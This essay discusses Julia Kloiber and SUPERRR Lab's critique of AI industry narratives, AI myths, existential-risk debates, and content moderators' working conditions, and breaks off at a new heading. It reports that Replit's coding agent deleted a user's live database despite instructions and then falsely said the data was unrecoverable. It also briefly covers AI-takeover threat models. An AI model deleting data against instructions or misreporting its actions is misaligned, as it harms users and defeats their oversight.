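# Julia Kloiber on the AI industry's account of AI and who should govern the technology

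## Who Julia Kloiber is and where she sets out her views

Julia Kloiber is a digital policy campaigner and columnist in Berlin. She co-founded and runs SUPERRR Lab, a feminist non-profit that works on the social effects of digital technology. In columns, talks and public events, she argues that technology companies set the terms of discussion about artificial intelligence, and that their account hides the labour behind AI systems and the power a few firms have gathered. Her experience is in open data, software funding and advising government, and her public biographies mention no work on building AI models.

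### From open data to SUPERRR

Kloiber's first large project, Code for Germany, dealt with open data rather than AI. The Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, an association that campaigns for open access to data and knowledge, launched it in July 2014, as Fiona Krakenbürger, the programme's community manager, wrote at the time. The idea came from Code for America, which had brought programmers together to work on the problems of their own cities. Local groups called OK Labs built applications and visualisations from data about their towns, which encouraged authorities to release more data. The programme's archived website lists Kloiber as project manager and co-founder.

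The Prototype Fund followed in 2016, according to Utopia Fest's speaker biography, *Julia Kloiber*. It pays for open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. SUPERRR Lab's short biography, also titled *Julia Kloiber*, credits her with founding both the fund and Code for Germany. "Co-founded" is safer, since Code for Germany's website uses that word for Code for Germany and Mozilla (2018) uses it for the fund.

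Kloiber then held a fellowship from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Werkleitz's *Julia Kloiber*, a biography from a German media-art organisation, dates the fellowship to 2018–2019, although SUPERRR's biography still describes it in the present tense. During the fellowship, she studied how technologies and policies should be designed to help with future challenges, and she planned to run campaigns and "develop new narratives". She was therefore interested in the stories people tell about technology several years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

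SUPERRR began in the same period, as a community rather than an organisation. According to Mozilla, Kloiber started it out of frustration with the lack of diversity in technology and the shortage of women in leading positions, and it brought together women from the arts, science, journalism, technology and activism in several countries. She co-founded the company in 2019. BMZ Digital.Global, a platform of the German development ministry, identifies Elisa Lindinger as the other co-founder in its interview *5 Questions for…Elisa Lindinger, Co-Founder SUPERRR Lab*. A 2019 conference biography, re:publica's *Julia Kloiber*, calls SUPERRR Lab a "feminist think tank and consultancy".

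SUPERRR Lab is a non-profit limited company whose stated aim is to research, test and spread the means for a just digital transformation. Its activity report, *Tätigkeitsbericht für das Jahr 2025*, covers AI alongside digital violence, consumer protection, children's rights online and the labour of people who prepare data. In it, SUPERRR says openly that it wants to help people see through hype and that it opposes visions of "Big Tech" that it considers hostile to human and fundamental rights. The report is in the lobby register of the Bundestag, the German parliament, where organisations that try to influence federal policy must register. SUPERRR is therefore a party to the debate about AI that it describes. It does not seem to reject the technology outright, since in 2025 it saw a need to adopt rules for using AI systems in its own work.

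### Her column and her advisory posts

*Julia Kloiber*, a biography from the Austrian art and technology institute Ars Electronica, says she writes a monthly column for the German edition of *MIT Technology Review*. The column is the main place where she argues about AI under her own name. The biography is undated but lists a seat on a government board whose work finished around the end of 2024, so it is weak evidence that the column still appears every month.

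That board advised on Germany's national digital strategy. The federal cabinet adopted the strategy in August 2022, and later that year the digital ministry, the BMDV, appointed 19 people from industry, universities and civil society, including Kloiber, to help ministries carry it out. European Forum Alpbach's *Julia Kloiber*, a speaker page from 2024, still describes her as serving. DigitalService's *Forderungen und Impulse für eine digitale Zukunft*, the board's closing report from December 2024, lists her among 17 members. The strategy covered a parliamentary term that ended early in 2025, and SUPERRR's biography no longer lists the post, so it appears to have ended.

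Her seat at DigitalService, a company owned by the federal government that develops software for public authorities, is harder to date. Several biographies understate the position by placing her on the company's "advisory board". In December 2022, DigitalService (2022) announced that she would stay on its supervisory board, which oversees the company's management, as the representative of civil society among eight members. SUPERRR's biography still lists the seat, but it also has the outdated line about Mozilla, so it cannot prove that she holds the seat in 2026. The biography also places her on advisory boards for Wikimedia's open-science work and for the Postcode Lottery in Germany.

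Kloiber criticises how governments and the public talk about AI, but she is not simply an outsider. These positions gave her a recognised role in German digital policy for some years. She learned how ministries work, though this does not mean that they took her advice.

### The terms of the argument

Kloiber objects to what can be called "industry framing", an account of what AI is, promises or threatens that comes mainly from the companies selling it. In *Meet the residents*, an interview with Publix, the Berlin house for journalism where SUPERRR has its office, she says she wants to break through "the marketing echo chamber surrounding artificial intelligence". The interview is undated, but she mentions a SUPERRR gathering of 2025 as having taken place two weeks earlier. Her complaints suggest that people with nothing to sell also help spread the companies' message. She describes daily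 invitations to panels, calls for funding and columns about AI, and a fear of missing out that has spread even among non-profit organisations.

Other German critics make similar arguments. In *Mythos der Maschine*, an article in the social-science journal *PROKLA*, Heiland, Schütt and colleagues (2024) argue that the hype turns technology into a myth by casting AI as a revolution and a saviour, while AI in fact helps large technology companies concentrate power. Kloiber is therefore not alone in her position, but agreement among critics who share a starting point does little to show that the starting point is right.

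Two further terms describe what people fear from AI, and the same person can fear both. "Present harms" are the damage that AI systems and their production already do, for example when a system discriminates against applicants, helps an employer watch staff, or depends on badly paid labour. "Existential risk" is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

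In the public debate of 2023 they nevertheless became rival causes. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The risks it listed ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilisation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied within days. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and neglected the harm companies were already doing by exploiting workers, stealing data and concentrating power. In May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and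 Anthropic signed it, which gave critics the further argument that a company may profit from describing its product as powerful enough to end the world. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, answered that societies can manage several risks at once. That is hard to dispute logically, but much of the quarrel was over attention, money and invitations from governments writing the rules, all of which were more limited.

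Kloiber's complaint in the Publix interview does not fit neatly into that quarrel. She says that AI hype drowns out political subjects people ought to be discussing, such as the shift to the right, monopolies and dependence on other people's infrastructure. She does not mention extinction there. Someone could share her irritation at how much attention AI gets and hold almost any view about existential risk.

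"Data work" covers the human labour of sorting, labelling, filtering and checking material for AI systems and online platforms. Some data workers label pictures so that a model can learn from them. Others are content moderators, who review posts, images and videos and remove those that break the law or a platform's rules. Many work for outsourcing firms on behalf of better-known technology companies. In her interview with BMZ Digital.Global, Lindinger describes preparing data and training models as precarious and sometimes traumatising work, often moved to poorer countries while the profits stay in industrialised ones. A moderator who deletes violent videos keeps a social network usable, but this work may have little or no connection to an AI product, so evidence about moderators does not necessarily apply to people who label training data.

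The last term is SUPERRR's own. SUPERRR Lab's *Feminist Tech Policy* starts from the claim that digital policy is social policy, because it decides matters such as access, participation and fairness. "Feminist" here means intersectional. The approach looks at how disadvantages such as sexism, racism and poverty combine, not only at women's issues, and it begins with the groups that bear most of the harm from digitisation. SUPERRR Lab's *Towards a Feminist Tech Policy* adds the environment, maintenance and care, the last two of which discussions of innovation tend to overlook. If a city wanted a chatbot to handle benefit claims, an official following this approach would ask who gets a wrong answer and has no time to appeal, who will look after the system in five years, and whether the city needs it at all.

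SUPERRR has worked on such ideas since 2019. Since 2022 it has also run a dedicated project, funded by the Open Society Foundations, aimed at politicians and officials in Berlin and Brussels. The organisation concedes that a basic understanding of what feminist digital policy specifically means is still lacking. At this stage, feminist digital policy resembles a list of questions to ask about a technology more than a pass-or-fail test, and two people could apply it to the same system and disagree.

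### What she has left on record

Kloiber has set out her views on AI in short pieces, mostly in German. Her columns are the best evidence of what she thinks and how she reasons. A column can be right about AI companies but has little space to prove it, and any figure or study it cites is only as reliable as its source.

Kloiber's three-page practitioner's article, *Putzkräfte der digitalen Plattformen* ("Cleaners of the digital platforms") (Kloiber, 2024), draws on her meetings with content moderators and describes how they resist mental strain, poor pay and exploitation. It appeared in *WSI-Mitteilungen*, a journal from the research institute of the Hans Böckler Foundation, which belongs to the German trade-union movement. According to the journal's summary, "many" moderators develop conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder. Kloiber's account deserves to be taken seriously because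 she has listened to moderators, but finding out how many are affected would require a survey or a clinical study.

The same limit applies to testimony in general. A moderator's account of a shift, a contract or a dismissal is direct evidence of what that worker reports having gone through. But workers who come to a meeting to organise against their employers probably have more grievances than those who stay at home, so their accounts are weak evidence of how common an experience is. Pay slips, court records and research with a wider sample can help to establish that.

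Kloiber's talks sometimes combine testimony with argument. In 2023, she and Daniel Motaung gave a joint keynote, *Content Moderation*, at re:publica, a large Berlin conference on digital society. They spoke about how moderators are exploited and have tried to organise. Motaung, unlike Kloiber, had been a moderator and could speak about the job from experience.

SUPERRR also holds workshops and gatherings. In 2025 it brought people from across Europe together to imagine digital futures without violence. Kloiber puts the number at almost 60 in the Publix interview, while SUPERRR's activity report puts it at 55. The organisers invited people who are seldom heard in digital policy, including sex workers, social workers and staff of women's shelters. Such a meeting can bring up problems that officials have missed, but it cannot establish what Europeans in general want, because the organisers chose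 the guests for their particular experience. The same caution will apply to the AI workshops that SUPERRR began planning with a Berlin district library for 2026.

*Superrr News*, SUPERRR Lab's list of announcements, includes a contribution to a Bundestag committee hearing on working conditions in content moderation. *Rechenschaftsbericht SuperrrLab 2023*, the organisation's annual report for 2023, records a workshop on digital futures at the federal government's Digital Summit in November and another, on AI and fundamental rights, at the invitation of the Foreign Office in December. These entries show that SUPERRR had access to parliament and government, but not whether a law or a budget changed as a result.

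Kloiber herself led the 2023 workshop at the Digital Summit, while SUPERRR's advocacy team ran the one for the Foreign Office that year. She manages the organisation, but that doesn't by itself make what was said at the Foreign Office workshop her view. She is responsible for what she signs or says under her own name. In the Publix interview she says "we" almost throughout, so she is stating SUPERRR's position in her own words.

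Collective texts need more careful attribution. Kloiber wrote the Feminist Tech Principles, SUPERRR Lab's guidelines for people who make decisions about technology, with Nushin Yazdani, Lindinger and others. She put her name to the result, but readers can't tell which sentences she drafted or argued against. Lindinger's interviews express her own views, including her half-joking suggestion that women may use AI less than men because they are being rational. That remark could easily be misattributed to Kloiber because the two founded SUPERRR together. SUPERRR also published a manifesto whose demands are those of the content moderators in Germany who signed it. When Kloiber quotes a moderator in an article, the description of the work is the moderator's, but she is responsible for choosing it.

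## Her argument against the industry's stories about AI

Two of Kloiber's columns for the German *MIT Technology Review* are titled *Die KI-Illusion* ("The AI illusion") and *Sagt die Apokalypse ab* ("Call off the apocalypse"). She set out her case in a 2026 essay for Publix, *The AI Hype Is Not A Niche Topic*, which she built around a visit to a large public library in Amsterdam.

Kloiber argues mainly against the sense that AI is inevitable. She names three stories that SUPERRR discussed with a room full of librarians: that AI will take people's jobs, that it is the future, and that it cannot be stopped. Her argument is roughly as follows, though she leaves the first step implicit. People who believe that nobody can stop a technology have no reason to discuss whether they want it, so the decision falls to the companies and experts who are already making it. But people can stop parts of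 it, and sometimes do, so the discussion is worth having. For Kloiber, its most important question is what kind of society people want to live in.

Her example is a very large private data centre under construction in the west of Amsterdam, where the grid is already short of capacity. Corinne Cath, a Dutch academic who spoke at SUPERRR's event, said the centre could use as much electricity as the whole city. Kloiber writes that connecting it to the grid would take up the capacity for ten thousand new homes and public buildings. She also cites the United States, where local groups halted or delayed projects worth more than $60 billion in a few months of 2025.

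The Amsterdam comparison is a projection about an unfinished building, and the American total counts delays as well as cancellations. Still, later events supported Kloiber's argument. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). These votes refute the claim that nobody can stop a particular data centre. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that AI development will continue, since a company that loses in one county can build in another. Kloiber herself notes that investment in AI is at an all-time high.

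### The myths and the evidence of late 2026

SUPERRR has turned the same argument into a list of myths, with answers that are the organization's rather than Kloiber's alone. In January 2026 Kloiber, Lindinger and Katharina Mosene of netzforma*, an association for feminist internet policy, opened a series of library talks in the Berlin district of Pankow. SUPERRR's unsigned text *AI Myths* answers three of the stories they discussed. Its 22-page booklet, *Taking a Look at the most common AI myths & debunking them* (2026), later collected eight myths.

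SUPERRR first responds that there is no such thing as "the AI". The term covers many methods of machine learning, and a program that recognises printed letters differs from a large language model in its data, uses, risks and carbon footprint. It concludes that people should name the method they want to discuss. This rule is sound for a library that wants to scan its old card catalogue, but it helps less with general-purpose models. A single product can now read scanned pages, translate them, write code and rank job applicants, so a citizen learns more from hearing what it is used for than which method it relies on.

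SUPERRR also wants people to stop describing AI as if it were human, and says it understands or deceives about as much as a vacuum cleaner does. Whether a model understands anything is an open philosophical question, but the comparison is a poor guide to how AI behaves. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks on its own. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted his project's live database although he had told it to change nothing, and then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Whether or not that counts as lying, people who use such an agent have to plan for false reports, which they don't have to do with a vacuum cleaner.

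SUPERRR rejects the promise that progress will solve AI's resource problem. It expects large models to keep needing a lot of energy, and takes the companies' interest in nuclear power as a sign that they expect this too. It thinks efficiency will improve only to a limited extent, while agents will constantly send data from people's phones to data centres for tasks such as booking a restaurant table.

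SUPERRR seems to have underrated the gains in efficiency. Google reported in August 2025 that the energy used by a typical text request to its Gemini assistant had fallen 33-fold in a year. But these savings do not lower total energy use if people make many more requests and companies build larger systems. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that the world's data centres would more than double their electricity use by 2030, counting AI and everything else they run. SUPERRR is probably right about the total, which is what matters to a city with a grid near capacity.

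SUPERRR's answer to the myth that AI can predict the future has aged worst. Models learn from old books, old photographs and officials' past decisions, so SUPERRR concludes that they reproduce the past "by definition". It argues that newer data will not help because more and more of it is "slop", poor material produced by AI. The reasoning works for a system that learns from old decisions about benefits, which will tend to treat a group unfairly if officials did. As a general claim, it would also rule out human forecasting, because people too have only the past to learn from. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

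SUPERRR also misreports a figure on slop. It writes that, according to a 2024 analysis, large language models had already translated 57% of the content on the internet. The number appears to come from Brian Thompson and colleagues' *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024). They found that 57% of the sentences that had translations online existed in three or more languages, and took this as a sign of machine translation. The figure is a share of translated sentences, not of everything on the internet, and it isn't specific to large language models.

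SUPERRR has a stronger case when its booklet lists "AI is a well-oiled machine" as a myth. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. A model that answers correctly once may still fail on a repeat, which matters a good deal if it is put in charge of benefit claims.

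"AI will take our jobs" appears both in the booklet and among the stories Kloiber took to Amsterdam. Current employment figures don't support the prediction that most people will soon be out of work. US unemployment stood at 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). But AI has already taken some people's jobs. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and saw AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology sector, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The count may be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted anyway, or too low, because it leaves out posts that companies chose not to refill. All these figures also cover a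 period when most of the models in use were weaker than today's.

Counting layoffs also leaves out the effect on people who keep their jobs. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer criticise AI from the left and argue that it can push down wages even when it does the work worse than a person, because an employer only needs a substitute that is cheap and barely good enough. They compare this to fast fashion and IKEA furniture, which spread because of their price even though many of the products soon fall apart. If they are right, calling the story a myth could leave workers badly prepared, because the threat of replacement can lower their pay even if they are never replaced.

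The booklet's sixth myth, "Get on board with AI, or you'll be left behind", is close to the fear of missing out among non-profits that Kloiber complains about in her Publix interview. At the end of its text on the January event, SUPERRR responds to this kind of pressure by saying that people do not have to run after everything and can decide what they want technology for and where to stop. That is good advice for an organisation with no clear use for AI. Distillations/Constellations' *AI myths and AI slop* (2026), a newsletter by a speaker at the third January session, cites an MIT Media Lab report in which 95% of organisations that had invested in generative AI saw no measurable return.

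That figure concerns organisations, but individuals may have less freedom. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that by late November 2026 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. A young mathematician who refuses to use it still competes for jobs with everyone who does. Someone who abstains alone may fall behind, as the myth predicts, so the "we" in SUPERRR's "we have the choice" has to be a profession, a city or a country that can set a rule for all its members.

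### Who profits from warnings of catastrophe

The booklet's last myth is "AI will become our overlord". In its announcement of a library talk, Rausgegangen's *KI*, SUPERRR also lists the belief that AI will soon be more intelligent than humans among the narratives it wants to question, and says it aims to get beyond both hype and fear. Kloiber's Publix essay does not mention extinction or claim that companies profit from talk of it.

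Two other critics, Müller and Spielkamp, do claim this in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a September 2025 position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They argue that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about because it costs nothing today. Either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or it does not and profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, the company can fund safety research and look responsible, while fewer people ask about its effects on the environment or the emotional manipulation of its users.

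A similar suspicion came up at the third January session, which Kloiber facilitated. A visitor had at first thought it a good sign that Anthropic had published a "constitution" for Claude, but now had doubts. In reply, Distillations/Constellations argues that publishing a constitution for a product creates a myth, because it suggests that the product has rights and as much influence as a country. It also argues that people who gain from spending on AI deliberately spread such myths. The newsletter does not attribute these views to Kloiber.

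An argument from who benefits can do only so much. Suppose a company would warn of disaster whether or not the danger was real, because the warning makes its product sound powerful. In terms of probability, a warning should change the odds of danger by the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{danger})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{no danger})}$$

This company would be equally likely to give its warning whether or not the danger was real, so the warning is not evidence either way, and a listener should be exactly as worried as before. Concluding that the danger is a myth requires separate evidence.

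Claude's constitution is good publicity, but it also has a use in training. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), that training older Claude models on documents about the constitution helped reduce their misbehaviour in tests. In December 2026 another team at the company wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Both statements come from a company with an interest in the matter, though the second does little to promote it.

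Commercial interest also does little to explain warnings from people who are not selling AI, though those people could be wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, including that people could lose control of it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI with human feedback, left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a non-profit research centre. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22% in *My views on "doom"* (2023).

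Her argument fits even less well when a warning comes with a demand that would hurt the companies. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for the six-month pause in 2023, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton signed it. A company that hopes to sell such a system gains nothing from a ban, and the condition of public support is close to Kloiber's own wish that companies and experts should not decide alone. The signatures are weaker evidence about the risk of extinction itself, because people can want a ban for many reasons, and the signers ranged from AI researchers to the political strategist Steve Bannon.

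Müller and Spielkamp's argument about longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now, is stronger than the one about profit. Longtermists often multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. By that method, a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten trillion future people is worth ten million lives. Almost no present concern can outweigh such numbers, and human rights cannot be included in the calculation at all. Müller and Spielkamp add that the probabilities are personal judgements, which researchers collect by polling experts about something that has never happened. They accept that future people matter and that long-term risks deserve attention, but they object to a method that always puts preventing extinction first.

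This is a good objection to longtermist arithmetic, but Christiano's warning does not depend on that arithmetic. A 10% chance of losing the eight billion people now alive is an expected loss of 800 million, even without counting future generations. The complaint about personal judgements still applies, since there are no past AI takeovers to count, but it applies equally to anyone who is confident that the risk is tiny.

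Müller and Spielkamp also accuse both enthusiasts and pessimists of assuming that technology advances inevitably. One of their examples is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in *Time* in 2023 that governments should shut down advanced AI development. He is an odd example, because a person who demands a shutdown must believe that one is possible, and Yudkowsky agrees with Kloiber on that point.

Present harms and existential risk are also harder to separate once AI systems act on their own. When Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, the company's chief executive apologised publicly and announced that test data would be kept more strictly apart from live data. A failure of control can therefore hurt a company well before any catastrophe, which weakens the argument that such risks have no consequences for companies.

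A deleted database is a present harm, though a minor one, and a small instance of a system doing what its user had forbidden. It is far less serious than what Bareis, Ackerl and Heil describe in their review of the assumptions behind existential-risk scenarios, where a power-seeking intelligence seizes critical infrastructure or control over all of humanity.

A defender of Kloiber's priorities could reply that such a case calls for the work AlgorithmWatch recommends. Governments can ask who gave the agent access to live data, who has to report a failure, and who pays for the damage without a theory of superintelligence, and institutions that can enforce answers would be useful in almost any future. This reply is convincing about where governments should start. It is less convincing if much more dangerous systems arrive soon, because institutions take time to build and holding someone accountable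 afterward doesn't help if the harm can't be undone.

### The objection that hype is the wrong target

Blix and Glimmer object to the criticism of hype for a different reason. They define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something, now or soon, when it can't. Calling something hype is therefore a technical claim, and they think most of AI's problems lie elsewhere. Ending all the exaggeration would solve hardly any problems, because the political projects that AI serves would remain.

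Their clearest case is "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that uses AI to cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech conflicts with government policy. The software will flag the wrong people, but Blix and Glimmer argue that these errors help the programme, because people who cannot predict whom it will catch will all keep quiet. A more accurate system would still serve a policy of deportation and censorship. They offer more argument than evidence about motives here, but the general point does not depend on this one programme. Critics of hype who show that a tool performs worse than advertised will not persuade people who are content with how it works.

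Kloiber uses the word "hype" freely, and a series about myths invites this criticism, but it mostly doesn't apply to her own argument. Her point about the Amsterdam data centre would hold even if every promise about AI came true, because the homes would still lack electricity. In her Publix interview, she objected that hype crowds out subjects such as monopolies and the shift to the right, which is a complaint about the political agenda rather than about what the software can do. Blix and Glimmer also acknowledge that many people who attack hype understand the politics well.

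The objection does apply to some of SUPERRR's answers. The vacuum cleaner and the claim that models can only reproduce the past are both meant to make AI seem less impressive, so they become less convincing with each new ability. The objection also partly applies to Blix and Glimmer, who write that AI is "inherently unsuited" to telling truth from nonsense. This is also a claim about ability, and better models or outside checks on their output could weaken it. Kloiber's question about who decides, and who gives up the electricity, becomes more pressing if the technology works.

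## What content moderators told her about the labour behind AI

Kloiber also objects that the industry's account of AI leaves out the human work that goes into digital systems. In her article for *WSI-Mitteilungen*, she writes that people would still rather talk about AI than about this work. Her evidence comes mainly from two meetings of content moderators in 2023, in Berlin and Nairobi.

### The meetings in Berlin and Nairobi

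About 50 moderators from across Germany met on 9 and 10 March 2023 in the basement of the services union ver.di in Berlin. SUPERRR and ver.di hosted them with the non-profit Aspiration and Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports technology workers in legal disputes. In her announcement of the event, *Moderators of the World Unite*, Kloiber said that the participants would "build collective power" and demand better pay. Moderators from different companies had not shared their experiences like this before. Kloiber blamed the companies' "culture of secrecy" for that in a re:publica interview, *#rp23 keynote speaker Julia Kloiber* (2023).

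On 1 May, 150 moderators met in a hotel conference room in Nairobi. Most had come to Kenya from other African countries, including Nigeria, Ethiopia and South Africa, because work at home was scarce. Kloiber writes that almost all of them had lost their jobs without notice a few days earlier. Their employer, the outsourcing firm Sama, had announced in January that it was giving up content moderation, so the closure was less sudden than her wording suggests. One man compared the job to being sent without safety equipment into a mine that might collapse.

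The moderators told her that they often viewed several hundred videos, pictures or texts a day, including executions, child abuse and war crimes. Their employers recorded every mouse movement and how long they spent on each post. Bonuses and promotion depended on speed and performance, often judged by criteria that the workers never saw. The firms offered "well-being coaching", which the moderators considered useless. In Germany, some workers' residence permits depended on the job, and they felt that their employers used this to pressure them.

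Kloiber's figure of 3,000 videos a day is less reliable than the "several hundred" in her article. She gave it in June 2023, when she spoke to the Bundestag's digital committee with two moderators, Cengiz Haksöz and Daniel Motaung. According to the verbatim minutes, the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 40. Sitzung* (2023), she asked the members to imagine watching the first and last 15 seconds of a video and judging it, 3,000 times a day. At normal speed that would take 25 hours. An eight-hour shift has room for at most 960 such videos, which fits "several hundred". Someone who checks short texts might reach 3,000.

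The claim about bonuses doesn't apply everywhere either. Haksöz, who moderated Meta's content for the outsourcing firm Telus International in Essen, told the committee that he got nothing for meeting his targets. Kloiber said that outsourced moderators in Germany earn the same after five years as on their first day. Her article must therefore describe other workplaces, which she doesn't name. Haksöz did confirm that Telus counted his reviews and watched his breaks. On residence permits, he said only that the company took advantage of immigrants' situation. He could not say that it deliberately chose them in order to exploit them.

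Kloiber said moderators earned €14.40 an hour, a fifth above the German minimum wage of €12 at the time. That is low for a job that requires knowing a country's politics, its slang and a rulebook that keeps changing. According to Haksöz, moderators' exposure to violence depends on which queue they work in. He said the queues for private messages contain more abuse, while his own was mostly cleaned up before it reached him.

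Reporting from Nairobi supports the general picture. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, describes a Sama moderator, given the pseudonym Wabe, who had taught science to university students before he took the job. A few weeks in, he recognised the faces of friends in the content he was reviewing. Foxglove's *Breaking the code of silence* (2023), an account of the Berlin meeting by one of its hosts, reports that many moderators said they stayed because they wanted to make the internet safer for their own families, and that their employers' lack of respect angered them most. Complaints about pay tend to obscure both points.

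### How many moderators these accounts represent

Kloiber acknowledges that nobody knows how many moderators there are worldwide, partly because so many work for subcontractors. Haksöz put the number in Germany at 5,000 or more. Sekuler, a researcher who supported the campaign for Haksöz, gives about the same figure in *Content Moderator in Germany Talks Back and Gets Sent on Leave*, but may have got it from the campaigners. If the figure is roughly right, the Berlin meeting brought together about 1% of the country's moderators, all of them willing to travel to an event about organising.

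Kloiber writes that "many" of the moderators she had dealt with in recent months had developed post-traumatic stress disorder or other conditions, which is a more careful claim about mental illness than the one in the journal's summary of her article.

*Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024), a survey of 213 commercial moderators by Ruth Spence and colleagues, gives a better idea of how common such problems are. Just over a quarter had moderate to severe distress on standard psychological questionnaires, which is enough to justify the word "many". Those who saw disturbing material more often reported more distress and more secondary trauma, the harm that comes from witnessing other people's suffering. Supportive colleagues seemed to reduce the effect. The questionnaires don't amount to a diagnosis, and a survey taken at one point in time can't prove that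 the job caused the distress, but the pattern is what one would expect if it did.

The figures from Kenya are much worse. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, examined 144 of the 185 former moderators who were suing Meta and Sama. According to the report their lawyers filed in December 2024, 81% had severe or extremely severe post-traumatic stress disorder, mostly at least a year after leaving the job. A clinical examination is better evidence of illness than a questionnaire, but these were volunteers from a group seeking damages, so the 81% cannot be generalised to all moderators. Meta would not comment on the medical evidence because of the lawsuit. It said that it requires its contractors to provide counselling, round-the-clock on-site support and private healthcare, and that moderators can blur images or view them in black and white.

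### How outsourcing moves responsibility

Kloiber argues that technology companies outsource responsibility along with the work. The platform writes the rules on what to delete and supplies the software moderators use to apply them. The outsourcing firm recruits the moderators, signs their contracts and pays them. Moderators also sign non-disclosure agreements, which can forbid them even to name the platform. Haksöz learned at his interview that he might see graphic content, but not which company it would come from.

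A moderator who becomes ill therefore has a claim against a little-known contractor, and the platform can say it never employed him. Kloiber told the committee that the German health system pays when moderators can no longer work, so the public bears part of the cost. The platform can also change contractors. Motaung told the committee that Sama dismissed about 260 moderators in Nairobi when its contract with Facebook ended, that their jobs went to another firm, Majorel, and that a blacklist kept them from applying there.

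TikTok has employed many of its Berlin moderators directly, which allows a partial comparison with outsourcing. Kloiber said these employees got lunch at work and could be promoted, unlike outsourced moderators. TikTok also used contractors in Germany, who reported seeing more violent material than the company's own staff. This suggests that direct employment improves the job, though it could also mean that companies give their own staff the easier work.

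### The connection to AI

Kloiber expects the spread of AI to create more demand for moderators and data workers, because people have to prepare the data used to train it. Her example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that researchers used to train and compare image-recognition systems. She writes that more than 45,000 people worked on it. She had told the Bundestag that the number was 46,000, a figure she took from a talk by Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation.

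Her figure is correct, if slightly low. Slides by the ImageNet team give 49,000 workers from 167 countries between 2007 and 2010, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) repeats the number. ImageNet shows that AI has depended on a great deal of human labour, but it is a poor example of the trauma she describes. Its workers did small paid tasks on Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk, where they checked whether a picture showed a particular object. In the best-known version of the dataset, 118 of the 1,000 categories are dogs.

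Labelling can also be done by a supervised team rather than as anonymous piecework. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a new effort to relabel ImageNet this way. Annotators prepared for each category before labelling it, worked where possible on subjects they already knew, and received individual feedback throughout.

Sama's work for OpenAI would have supported Kloiber's argument better, because the distressing work went directly into an AI product. *Time* reported in January 2023 that Sama employees in Kenya had read and labelled descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for their pay and mental health care, which is the division of responsibility that Kloiber objects to. AlgorithmWatch's *Moderators* (2023) also connects such work to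 AI, since a chatbot for general use needs people to identify toxic text first.

Ordinary moderation can also help train AI. Haksöz said that some queues at his workplace existed for this purpose, though he knew little about them because the company told its staff so little. Moderation and AI work also share employers. A job portal, Workeer's *Arbeitgeber*, lists a full-time post at Telus in Essen for a Czech-speaking "AI Prompt Evaluator", which pays from €2,800 a month and may not involve watching footage of executions.

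For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), the American non-profit TechEquity and the Communications Workers of America surveyed 160 people in the United States who label data or rate the output of AI systems, and interviewed 15 in depth. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about paying their bills. Because a union helped run the survey, it probably over-represents dissatisfied workers. It still found insecurity among people who work on AI itself in a rich country, which supports Kloiber's view that the problem isn't confined to poorer ones. These workers complained mainly about money and irregular hours rather than trauma.

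### From the manifesto to the labour court

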